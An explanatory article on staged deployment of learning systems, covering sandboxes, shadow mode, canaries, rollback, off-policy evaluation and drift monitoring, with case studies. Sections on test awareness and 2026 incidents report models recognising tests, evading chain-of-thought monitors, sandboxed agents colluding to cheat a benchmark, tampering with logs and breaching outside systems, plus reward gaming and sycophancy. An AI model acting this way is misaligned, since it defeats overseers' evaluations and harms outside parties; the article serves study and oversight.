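# Staged deployment of learning systems: from isolated tests to full scale, with monitoring and rollback

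## What is staged deployment, and what does it mean to stop safely?

Staged deployment means releasing a system in steps, with a check between steps and a way to go back if a check fails. Software companies made this routine. They give a new version to a small part of their users, compare it with the old version, and widen its use as long as it compares well. Developers now release *learning systems* in much the same way. These are software systems whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a spam filter, a chatbot or the vision system of a driverless car. Some stay fixed after release, and others keep learning from use. The decision point between two steps is called a *gate*, and it consists of a requirement for evidence and a person or rule to determine whether the evidence meets it.

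Thorough testing is not enough to justify releasing a learning system to everyone at once. One reason is that training infers the system's logic from examples, whereas programmers write a conventional program's logic in code that a reviewer can read. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) points out that a fault may therefore lie in the training data rather than in the code, and that the system may have to give answers in cases where nobody knows the correct one beforehand.

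Developers usually check a model by scoring it on data held out from training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) repeatedly trained models on the same data with the same design, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed that training starts from. The models scored about equally well on the held-out data but performed differently on stress tests, which probe behaviour with specially designed inputs. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. A developer who looks only at the held-out score is therefore choosing among these models more or less at random.

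Inputs also change after release. *Drift* is a change over time in the data that a system receives or in the relation that it learned to predict. For example, shoppers buy different things in December, and fraudsters abandon a method once it stops working. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, which describes safeguards the company introduced in 2025, lists drift among the reasons a model can do well offline and fail in service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a further problem with general-purpose AI, which people use in so many ways that nobody can design tests for every way it might fail. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed machine learning engineers for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*. The engineers release each change to a small fraction of users and then to larger ones, and evaluate it at every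 step.

### From sandbox to full scale

Suppose an online shop uses a model to decide refund requests. The model handles 200,000 requests a day and gets 98% of them right. In the other 4,000, the shop either refuses a refund it owes or pays one it does not owe. The model now in service is the *incumbent*. The shop's engineers have trained a new model, the *challenger*, that they hope will do better.

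They begin in a *sandbox*, an environment cut off from real customers and payment systems. There they can test the challenger with invented, absurd and hostile requests, and a disastrous answer does no harm. But the sandbox contains only the situations that somebody thought to include, so the main risk at this stage is false confidence.

Next they replay recorded requests, such as last month's, and compare the challenger's decisions with what turned out to be right. Uber requires this step because it can expose *regressions* (changes for the worse caused by a new version) that an average score hides. Recordings are limited, however, because the incumbent made the decisions in them. If it refused a claim and the customer gave up, nobody may have found out whether the claim was honest.

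In *shadow mode* the challenger receives live requests alongside the incumbent, and the shop records the challenger's decisions without acting on them. This lets engineers test the challenger on current requests at current volume. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that live traffic comes in batch sizes and lengths that a fixed test set does not reproduce. Customers run almost no risk, which probably helps explain why Uber had shadow testing in over 75% of its critical online uses by 2025. But shadow mode is passive, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses, because the incumbent still makes the decisions that take effect. Customers never receive the challenger's decisions, so they can't appeal its refusals, and swindlers can't learn which false claims it accepts.

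The *canary* is the first stage at which the challenger's mistakes affect real people. A small share of requests goes to the challenger and the rest stay with the incumbent. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance for engineers, gives the example of a version that fails on 20% of requests and serves 5% of traffic, which produces an overall failure rate of 1%. In the refund example, a 1% canary covers 2,000 requests a day. If the challenger is right only 96% of the time, it would make 80 mistakes a day on those requests, compared with 40 for the incumbent. At full scale it would add 4,000 mistakes a day. The fault is hard to see in the shop's overall error rate during the canary, because so few requests go to the challenger that the rate rises only from 2% to 2.02%. The engineers therefore have to look at each version's errors separately, as Google recommends.

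The challenger's share then grows during the *ramp-up*. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a scheme for Uber's apps and illustrates it with five one-day stages at 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% of users. At every point, the engineers choose whether to revert, stay or go on. They watch *guardrail metrics*, measures that must not get worse by more than a set margin. For the shop, these might be wrongful refusals, complaints and response time. As the share grows, the challenger receives rarer kinds of request and a heavier load, and any fault that earlier stages missed does more harm.

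Full deployment makes a new version harder to evaluate. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a control group of equal size runs alongside the new version through the first four stages, but none remains at 100%. From then on, engineers can compare the new version only with past results, which drift makes a poor baseline. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that even during the canary, the comparison takes place on shifting data, and the drift that prompted engineers to train a new version may have corrupted that version.

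All of this depends on a working *rollback*, which means returning to an earlier version and, where possible, undoing what the new one changed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* requires a tested rollback before full deployment. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) warns that restoring the model alone may not be enough, because the data transformations it depends on may also have to be rolled back.

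### Exposure, access and authority

The refund rollout stages *exposure*, the number of people or requests that the new version reaches. A developer can also stage *access*, who may use which version, and *authority*, what the system may do by itself. Access might start with employees, then extend to selected researchers, paying customers, and finally anyone. A refund model might at first only advise a clerk, later issue refunds that a clerk approves, and finally pay or refuse refunds on its own.

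Exposure, authority and access can change separately. A model that advises clerks on all 200,000 requests has full exposure but hardly any authority, while a canary that pays out unsupervised on 1% of them has full authority over those few requests. The three also differ in how easily the developer can reduce them. The shop can cut the challenger's share or bring back the clerks within minutes. Access is harder to withdraw, and the developer cannot withdraw it once people have downloaded the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that the model needs to run.

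### The staged release of GPT-2

The best-known early case of staged access is GPT-2, a language model from the AI company OpenAI. *Better language models and their implications* presented it on February 14, 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (weights) and could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, a figure it first gave as 117 million. It did not announce a plan to release the model in stages until May, when it also released a version with 355 million parameters. OpenAI said it had weighed, among other things, how easily people could generate coherent text with each size, what use it had seen so far, and how soon others would build the same thing.

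In August OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. By then four outside institutions had access to the unreleased full model. Cornell University studied whether people believe generated text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon looked at bias, and the University of Texas at Austin looked at whether software can detect the output. In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI thought a useful detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, but existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s.

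OpenAI released the full model on November 5, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). One reason it gave was that readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous size's, 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10. OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but conceded that it could not know of every threat.

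Other groups replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it, and by August OpenAI had talked to more than five of them. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version while OpenAI was still withholding its version. Two master's students with no experience in language modelling had built it using about $50,000 worth of computing time. Cohen told MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, saw little use in staging the release of something so easy to copy, but some value in the precedent. OpenAI gave a similar reason in November, when it finished the staged release to give the field a complete test case even though larger models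 were already out.

GPT-2 is weak evidence that staging prevents harm. The absence of visible misuse could be due to the delay, to the model's limited usefulness for spammers, or to OpenAI's limited view of what people did with it. OpenAI's announcements listed factors in its release decisions but gave no level of misuse that would have stopped the next release. The nine-month rollout did produce measurements that nobody had when it began in February. Staged access also depends on keeping the later stages secret, which can fail quickly. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI began in 2022 by offering its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

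### Three ways to stop

"Stopping" can mean ending a rollout, ending a test or ending the learning. Each needs its own criterion, because a mistake has different consequences in each case.

A *halt rule* is the criterion for stopping a rollout because of harm. Suppose the challenger that is right 96% of the time has reached half of all refund requests. Every day the rule fails to fire adds 2,000 wrong decisions. A false alarm only sends a sound challenger back for some days of checking, so it makes sense for a halt rule to err on the side of firing. But Google warns that operators may come to ignore a noisy canary check or switch it off. Engineers who look at the figures every hour also need a sequential test, a statistical test that allows repeated looks without producing extra false alarms. Halting is also only as safe as the version that takes over. The shop would go back to 4,000 mistakes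 a day, or more if drift has made the incumbent less accurate in the meantime.

An *advance rule* is the criterion for ending a test because there is enough evidence to expand. It is needed alongside the halt rule, which may not have triggered simply because there is too little data. In its first hour, a 1% canary handles about 83 refund requests. A challenger as good as the incumbent would get one or two of them wrong, and the bad one three or four, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Zhao and colleagues therefore use separate algorithms for raising alarms and for ramping up, and they allow the final rollout only when there is enough data to detect a decline of a chosen size. Expanding on too little evidence is the more harmful error here, but waiting also does harm. At full scale, a challenger that is right 99% of the time would prevent 2,000 mistakes a day, so each extra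 day at 1% lets 1,980 of them happen.

A *freeze rule* is the criterion for when a system should stop learning, and it matters only for systems that keep training after release. Suppose the refund model retrains on the outcomes of its own decisions. It wrongly refuses a certain kind of claim, discouraged customers stop filing such claims, and the new data contain nothing to correct the mistake. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. Such errors can persist and pass to later versions if the shop freezes the model too late, but freezing it too early lets drift make it outdated. Which error is worse depends on how fast the shop's customers change and how much the shop can trust the feedback.

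Practice offers little guidance on the freeze rule. The engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues retrained their models at intervals ranging from an hour to several months, and none reported a scientific procedure for choosing the interval. One called the choice "finger to the wind". Another said that feedback on live predictions always arrived at least two weeks late. With that delay, a team that retrains daily would deploy about fourteen more versions before learning that an earlier one had gone wrong.

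## What can a test in isolation show?

Engineers can test a system in isolation to find out what it can do and to see it fail without harming anyone. Isolated tests are less useful for estimating how often it will fail in service, because that depends partly on conditions that are absent from the test.

### What a sandbox cuts off

Suppose the shop turns its refund model into an *agent*, a system that takes actions through software tools. It can look up a parcel on the carrier's website, write to the customer and send money. Before testing it, the engineers close its network connections or restrict them to a short list of addresses. They give it test credentials (passwords and access keys for a dummy payment account). The agent works on copies of customer records, so it cannot alter the originals, and the engineers remove the names from the copies. They also cap its processor time and memory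 so that a runaway process cannot slow down the shop's other systems. They save outgoing e-mails to a folder instead of sending them, and reset the database after each run.

These barriers overlap on purpose. If somebody leaves the network open by mistake, an agent with dummy credentials can reach other people's websites but cannot pay anyone.

Each barrier also removes something the agent will meet later. The real carrier's site is sometimes down, and sometimes it lists a parcel as both lost and delivered, whereas the sandbox returns a clean answer that an engineer wrote. Records without names may hide a customer who claims under several spellings of their name. The engineers could let the agent query the live site, but then its mistakes would reach the carrier. Read-only access is a common compromise, though even a search query can carry a customer's details to an outsider.

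### The simulation gap

When real conditions are too dangerous or too slow to test in, engineers simulate them. The *simulation gap* is the difference between how a system performs in the simulation and how it performs in real conditions.

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested upgrades to a simulated robot that handles objects, running six rounds of upgrades with 15 random seeds. When they installed each new version directly, the robot completed 72.9% of its tasks, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. A staged process with a sandbox, shadow mode and a gate lowered task success to 67.4% and let through no unsafe version. Shadow mode exposed 40% of the regressions, which had not appeared in the sandbox. Both stages were simulated, and the gap between a simulation and a real workshop, with worn gears and bad light, is probably wider.

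Engineers often vary a simulator's settings at random so that a robot cannot pass by relying on one exact level of friction, but this covers only the settings they think to vary. They can check the simulator itself by running the incumbent through it, because the incumbent's record in service is known. If the refund incumbent makes mistakes on 0.5% of sandbox requests and 2% of real ones, the sandbox is too easy. Multiplying the challenger's sandbox error rate by four would not fix this, since the challenger may fail on different requests.

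### Estimating a new policy from old records

The main limit of recorded requests is that the incumbent made the decisions in them. *Off-policy evaluation* partly overcomes this by estimating a new policy's value from the records of an old one. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each case, possibly with some randomness.

Let the log contain $n$ cases. In case $i$, the system saw the information $x_i$ and took the action $a_i$, which led to a result $r_i$, for instance 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a mistake. The *inverse propensity* estimate of the new policy's value is

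$$\hat V(\pi_{\text{new}}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

where $\pi(a\mid x)$ is the probability that a policy takes action $a$ in case $x$. The fraction is a weight. Each action occurs in the log as often as the old policy chose it, and the weight rescales it to the frequency with which the new policy would choose it. On average this gives the right answer, but only if the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one might take. If the incumbent never sent claims above $500 to a clerk, the log contains no evidence about what clerks would have done with them, and no weight can supply it. The shop must also have recorded the probabilities, or be able to reconstruct them.

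Suppose the incumbent model refers a random 10% of requests to a human clerk and decides the rest. The shop is considering a policy that would refer a random 50%. Each referred request in the log then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each request the model decided gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The log holds 10,000 requests. Clerks got 990 of their 1,000 right and the model got 8,810 of its 9,000 right, for the usual overall accuracy of 98%. The new policy's estimated accuracy is (5 × 990 + 5/9 × 8,810) / 10,000, or about 98.4%.

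Half of that estimate comes from 1,000 requests. A common rule of thumb measures the loss of information by the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 10,000² / 27,778 = 3,600, so the 10,000 logged cases carry about as much information as 3,600 cases decided by the new policy.

An apparent fall in mistakes from 2% to about 1.6% could therefore be luck. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) addresses this with an algorithm that splits the log in two. The algorithm searches one part for a promising policy, then uses the other to calculate a lower confidence bound, a value that the policy's true performance exceeds with a chosen probability such as 95%. It adopts the policy only if that bound exceeds a required level, such as the incumbent's performance, and otherwise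 reports that it found no solution. The bound is calculated on separate data because a search through many candidates tends to pick one that was lucky on the data searched.

In the refund example, a standard approximation puts the new policy's mistake rate below about 1.8% with 95% confidence, so the shop would adopt it. With only 2,000 logged requests and the same proportions, the limit would be 2.2% and the shop would keep the incumbent. The approximation can fail when a few heavily weighted cases dominate. Hoeffding's inequality, a stricter bound that relies only on the largest possible weighted result, gives a limit of 7.7% for the 10,000 requests. Getting that limit below 2% would take about 1.9 million requests, more than nine days of the shop's traffic. Thomas and colleagues offered both approximate and strict bounds, including a strict one much tighter than Hoeffding's. As a rule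 for deciding when to advance, the method rightly keeps the incumbent when there is too little evidence.

The bound holds only if future requests resemble the logged ones. Long tasks are a bigger obstacle because the weights multiply when an agent makes several such choices in a row. After ten choices, one record could weigh as much as 5¹⁰, nearly ten million, and 10,000 logged sequences would carry less information than a single sequence run under the new policy. Off-policy evaluation is therefore much better suited to one-off decisions such as refunds or advertisements than to agents that take hundreds of steps.

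### When a model recognises the test

A spam filter given the same input behaves the same way in a test as in service, but a language model may detect signs that it is being tested and act on them. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. They often measure it through the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, put the rate at 1 to 2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model. He also described an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned testing less and misbehaved more. Such an intervention may disturb other things in the model too, but it is better evidence than a correlation that recognising tests had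 been improving the results. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said the model had often recognised the scenarios, and that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real extreme situations.

Ordinary tests are very easy for a model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It classified 98.9 to 100% of the runs from each group of tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Most of the clues were crude, such as exam-style questions. But a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. In the two groups of alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception and cheating, GPT-5.2's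 reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 1.2% of runs in one group and 26.8% in the other.

A test score can become meaningless if the model recognises the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers. The effect on safety tests is usually less clear. Anthropic found a "moderate effect" on Opus 4.6's alignment-related behaviour but did not think that this hid important problems, according to the broker Upstox's news site. Apollo, however, found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests but did not think that they provided much evidence, according to Ivanov's quotation from the model's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks).

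By November 2026 the figures were higher. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses what Anthropic found by inspecting Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states. Awareness of a test appeared to influence a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect in one environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative.

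OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Transformer reports that Apollo had already tested GPT-6 Astra and concluded that, because of that model's evaluation awareness, "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" either way.

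Some invented numbers illustrate Apollo's point. Suppose a sound model passes a safety test 99% of the time and an unsound one 40% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is sound by about 2.5. Now suppose the unsound model recognises the test 95% of the time and, when it does, behaves as well as the sound one. It then passes 96% of the time, and a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.03, so the shop, or any developer, would learn almost nothing from it.

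Knowing that it is being tested does not always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, for better or worse depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The models that most often misidentified the purpose also had the largest gaps. Some test failures may therefore come from misunderstanding the task, and no standard correction can convert a test score into a failure rate in service.

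### Testing on real conversations

One way to address this problem is to use real conversations instead of invented scenarios. Williams, Raymond and Carroll presented "production evaluations" in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues have since developed the idea into "deployment simulation". They take past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. If the company releases the model, the team grades real traffic in the same way to check its forecasts.

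The replayed conversations look like real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of them as tests, almost the same share as for real traffic. The team also got useful forecasts across several releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, up to GPT-5.4. Among types of misbehaviour that could be compared and whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. A set of prompts that had provoked earlier models into misbehaving predicted it correctly in 7 of 13.

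The simulation did less well against the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. Its predictions were closer in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better on the overall score the team had chosen in advance. Many rates had hardly changed, and an assumption of no change is hard to beat in those categories. Where rates changed more, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 categories. This comparison is more relevant to a gate, which exists to catch changes for the worse, though 11 categories is a small sample.

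The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. To find the cause, the team ran the incumbent check described above, putting GPT-5.4 through the simulation on its own real conversations. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software environments, and changes in what users asked mattered less. Without the environment differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

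Isolation and realism conflict again when the system being tested is an agent. An agent's behaviour depends on files, websites and other tools, which may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. This second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. A third model then tried to pick the real session from a pair. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, where guessing would give 50%. The team had refined the simulation over eight rounds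 against this kind of judge, so a more capable model might still detect differences.

OpenAI now uses the method in its release process, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section that forecasts misbehaviour from internal coding traffic. Outsiders lack such traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts for three GPT-5-series models were on average within a factor of about three of the real rates. But the errors were about 37 times larger in six categories tied to work by agents than in the rest, and WildChat contains little of that work.

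The method replays only one reply, so even with perfect data it does not show how a user would respond to that reply. It can also miss very rare failures, since one that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear among a million replayed ones. And if a new model gets tools that no past conversation involved, the method does not test how the model uses them.

### How isolation failed in 2026

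Tests of hacking ability are unusually hard to contain in a sandbox, because they test the skill that could break it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking such a test got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR, an independent evaluator, and the safety group Redwood Research. Between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a way to cheat throughout the benchmark, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. They also tried to tamper with logs.

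METR's August report found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face and that they seemed to want the scoring method more than the answers. OpenAI had described the aim as stealing solutions, according to the news site The Decoder. Test designers could remove one target by storing the answers more securely, but agents may still look for the scoring method if training has taught them to pursue high scores. METR has called for systematic records of such incidents and independent inquiries into the most serious ones.

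Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests before release. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a wider review of the company's recent internal tests. In tests run inside its own sandbox software, the company found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used several faulty settings, though without compromising any outside system.

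Both companies tightened their procedures. Anthropic added a rule for halting the test itself. A classifier looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and a mandatory alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. It also used the July incident to build a new test, in which a model faces a very hard or impossible task and may stray beyond its authorised target. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol strayed at a rate of 48% without its production safeguards, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI later added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be considered alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

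Tests built from real incidents can still be useful. After problems with a model that works on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the observed failures into tests. It found that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in deployment.

In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension protects the owners of those websites during testing, but Anthropic can no longer use these evaluations to learn how a new model behaves on a live site.

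## What should be watched once real users are exposed?

A canary gives engineers their first look at how real people respond to the challenger. There are six kinds of measurement they can use, and none is at once quick, cheap and complete. In the refund shop they would look like this:

| What to watch | Example | Delay | Cost | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service health | crashes, response time | seconds to minutes | low | wrong decisions that arrive promptly |
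| Input data | claim sizes, languages, missing fields | minutes to a day | low | changes in which claims are honest |
| Output statistics | share of refusals, average payout | minutes to a day | low | mistakes that leave the totals unchanged |
| Task quality | decisions graded by clerks or by a model | hours, or weeks if the shop waits for the true outcome | high for clerks, lower for a model | very rare faults and faults the graders do not look for |
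| User outcomes | appeals, repeat purchases | days to months | moderate, because it needs a control group | harm that customers do not notice or even like |
| Harm reports | complaints to staff, posts online | unpredictable | moderate, because people must read and reproduce them | harm to people who do not complain |

There is no settled way to combine these layers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), a report from the US standards agency that draws on three workshops and a literature review, records repeated calls for more guidance on methods.

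### Healthy servers, worse answers

A wrong refund decision takes about as long to compute as a right one, and the server reports success in both cases. Service measures therefore quickly reveal that a system has stopped answering, but they show little about the quality of its answers. Faults in quality have often lasted for weeks, whereas OpenAI restored ChatGPT and other affected services about three hours after a faulty configuration update began causing errors in July 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

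Service measures can improve while users are worse off. In autumn 2025, users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex complained that tasks were taking much longer, although the company's measured response times had improved. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that in a few sessions the model was retrying tasks with ever longer time limits. A task could therefore take longer even on faster servers.

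### Calibrating a grader

Measuring quality directly means judging the answers. Clerks who spend three minutes on each refund decision need 25 hours to check 500 of them, so developers often use a second language model as a *grader*. To calibrate it, people who know the task first rate a sample of answers. The engineers use part of this sample to adjust the grader's instructions and the rest to measure how well it matches the human ratings. Overall agreement is a poor measure because mistakes are rare. A grader that approved everything would agree with the clerks on 98% of the incumbent's decisions. The engineers need to know what share of mistakes the grader catches and what share of correct decisions it wrongly flags.

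Suppose the grader catches 80% of mistakes and wrongly flags 3% of correct decisions. If it flags a share $f$ of all decisions, the estimated mistake rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{f - 0.03}{0.80 - 0.03}$$

If the grader flags 4.5% of the incumbent's decisions and 6.1% of the challenger's, the estimated mistake rates are about 2% and 4%. About two thirds of the flags on the incumbent are false alarms.

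The correction is sensitive to small errors in the measured rate of wrongful flags. If the clerks rated only 500 correct decisions, the real rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 5%, and at 5% the formula would put the incumbent's mistake rate below zero. The difference between the two versions is more reliable, because it stays close to two percentage points across that range as long as the grader misjudges both versions in the same way. That may not hold if the challenger makes a new kind of mistake, so clerks have to keep rating fresh samples.

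### How a drift detector works

Even with good grades, engineers must distinguish a lasting change from a few bad days. The Page–Hinkley test, a method that goes back to the 1950s, does this by adding up deviations from the average. Let $x_t$ be the number of mistakes that clerks find on day $t$ in a random 500 decisions, and let $\bar x_t$ be the average so far. The test keeps a running sum

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (x_t - \bar x_t - \delta)$$

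and raises an alarm when $m_t$ exceeds its lowest value so far by more than $\lambda$. The tolerance $\delta$ makes the sum drift downwards in normal times, so that ordinary bad days do not build up.

After months of stable operation, the shop's average is 10 mistakes a day. The engineers choose a tolerance of 2 and a threshold of 20, and start the sum at zero. On four normal days the clerks find 9, 12, 8 and 10 mistakes. Subtracting 12 from each gives −3, 0, −4 and −2, so the sum falls to −9. Then a new kind of fraud appears, and the next three days bring 17, 21 and 20 mistakes. The sum rises to −4, 5 and 13. On the third day it is 22 above its lowest point, and the alarm goes off. (The average itself also rises a little, but after months of data three days hardly move it.)

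A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms but slower detection, and the same trade-off applies to the statistical rules for halting a rollout. Because of the tolerance, a permanent rise from 10 to 11 mistakes a day would probably go undetected for a very long time, although at full scale it would mean 400 more wrong decisions every day.

The same test works on input data, such as the average size of a claim, without any grading. But Arnold, Boston and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle*, point out that a change in the inputs does not necessarily make a model less accurate, so such detectors can produce many false alarms. For example, holiday shopping would set one off every December. Arnold and colleagues propose estimating accuracy instead. Engineers train a second model on graded test cases to predict how well the first one performs, run it on recent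 traffic, and alert an operator if the predicted accuracy falls. This avoids grading every new case, but the second model also learned from old cases. If swindlers learn to write claims that look exactly like honest ones, both the inputs and the predicted accuracy will look normal.

### Labels that arrive late

The most reliable evidence is the true outcome of a decision, which engineers call its *label*. Labels can take weeks to arrive, as one engineer interviewed by Shankar and colleagues complained. If mistakes double at full scale, the shop makes 4,000 extra mistakes a day. A detector that needs three days of labels would catch the problem after about 12,000 extra mistakes if clerks graded a sample the same day, but after about 68,000 if the labels arrived two weeks late.

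Late labels also make new versions look better than they are. Suppose half of all mistakes are discovered within a week and the rest within a month. A challenger that gets 4% of requests wrong would show a mistake rate of only 2% for its first week, the same as the incumbent's long-run rate. Engineers can avoid this error by comparing decisions of the same age. The incumbent's rate for that week would be only 1%, half the challenger's.

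That correction fails if the two versions make different kinds of mistake. Customers who are wrongly refused may appeal within days, but a swindler who is wrongly paid stays quiet, and the shop finds out only when the carrier's records arrive. A challenger that approves payments too readily would therefore do well in the early figures. A random sample that clerks check at once avoids both problems, so it is worth paying for during a rollout.

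### Damage that an average hides

Suppose 1% of the shop's customers write in Polish, and the challenger gets 20% of their requests wrong instead of 2%. At full scale it would make 400 mistakes a day on their requests instead of 40, but the overall mistake rate would rise only from 2% to 2.18%. Calculating the figures separately for each language, region, device and kind of request makes such problems easier to detect. Checking more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm, so the thresholds have to allow for the number of comparisons.

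OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a change in behaviour that did not show up as a falling test score. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and similar creatures in their metaphors. When OpenAI split the traffic by the personality that users had chosen for ChatGPT, the "Nerdy" setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of the rest of the traffic. The split led OpenAI to the cause, a training reward that favoured such metaphors.

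Engineers can break down metrics only by details they have recorded. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI changed its feedback command so that staff could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer. The team also modelled how user retention varied with hardware, software version and time of day. Some older hardware did slightly worse in tests, and the analysis gave this some support, so the team removed that hardware.

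### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An *A/B test* gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. It can make the wrong version look better if it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. The company had combined several changes to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The new version did well in offline tests, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but hands-on testing did not explicitly cover *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests, and the release checks did not measure it. OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' doubts.

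The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

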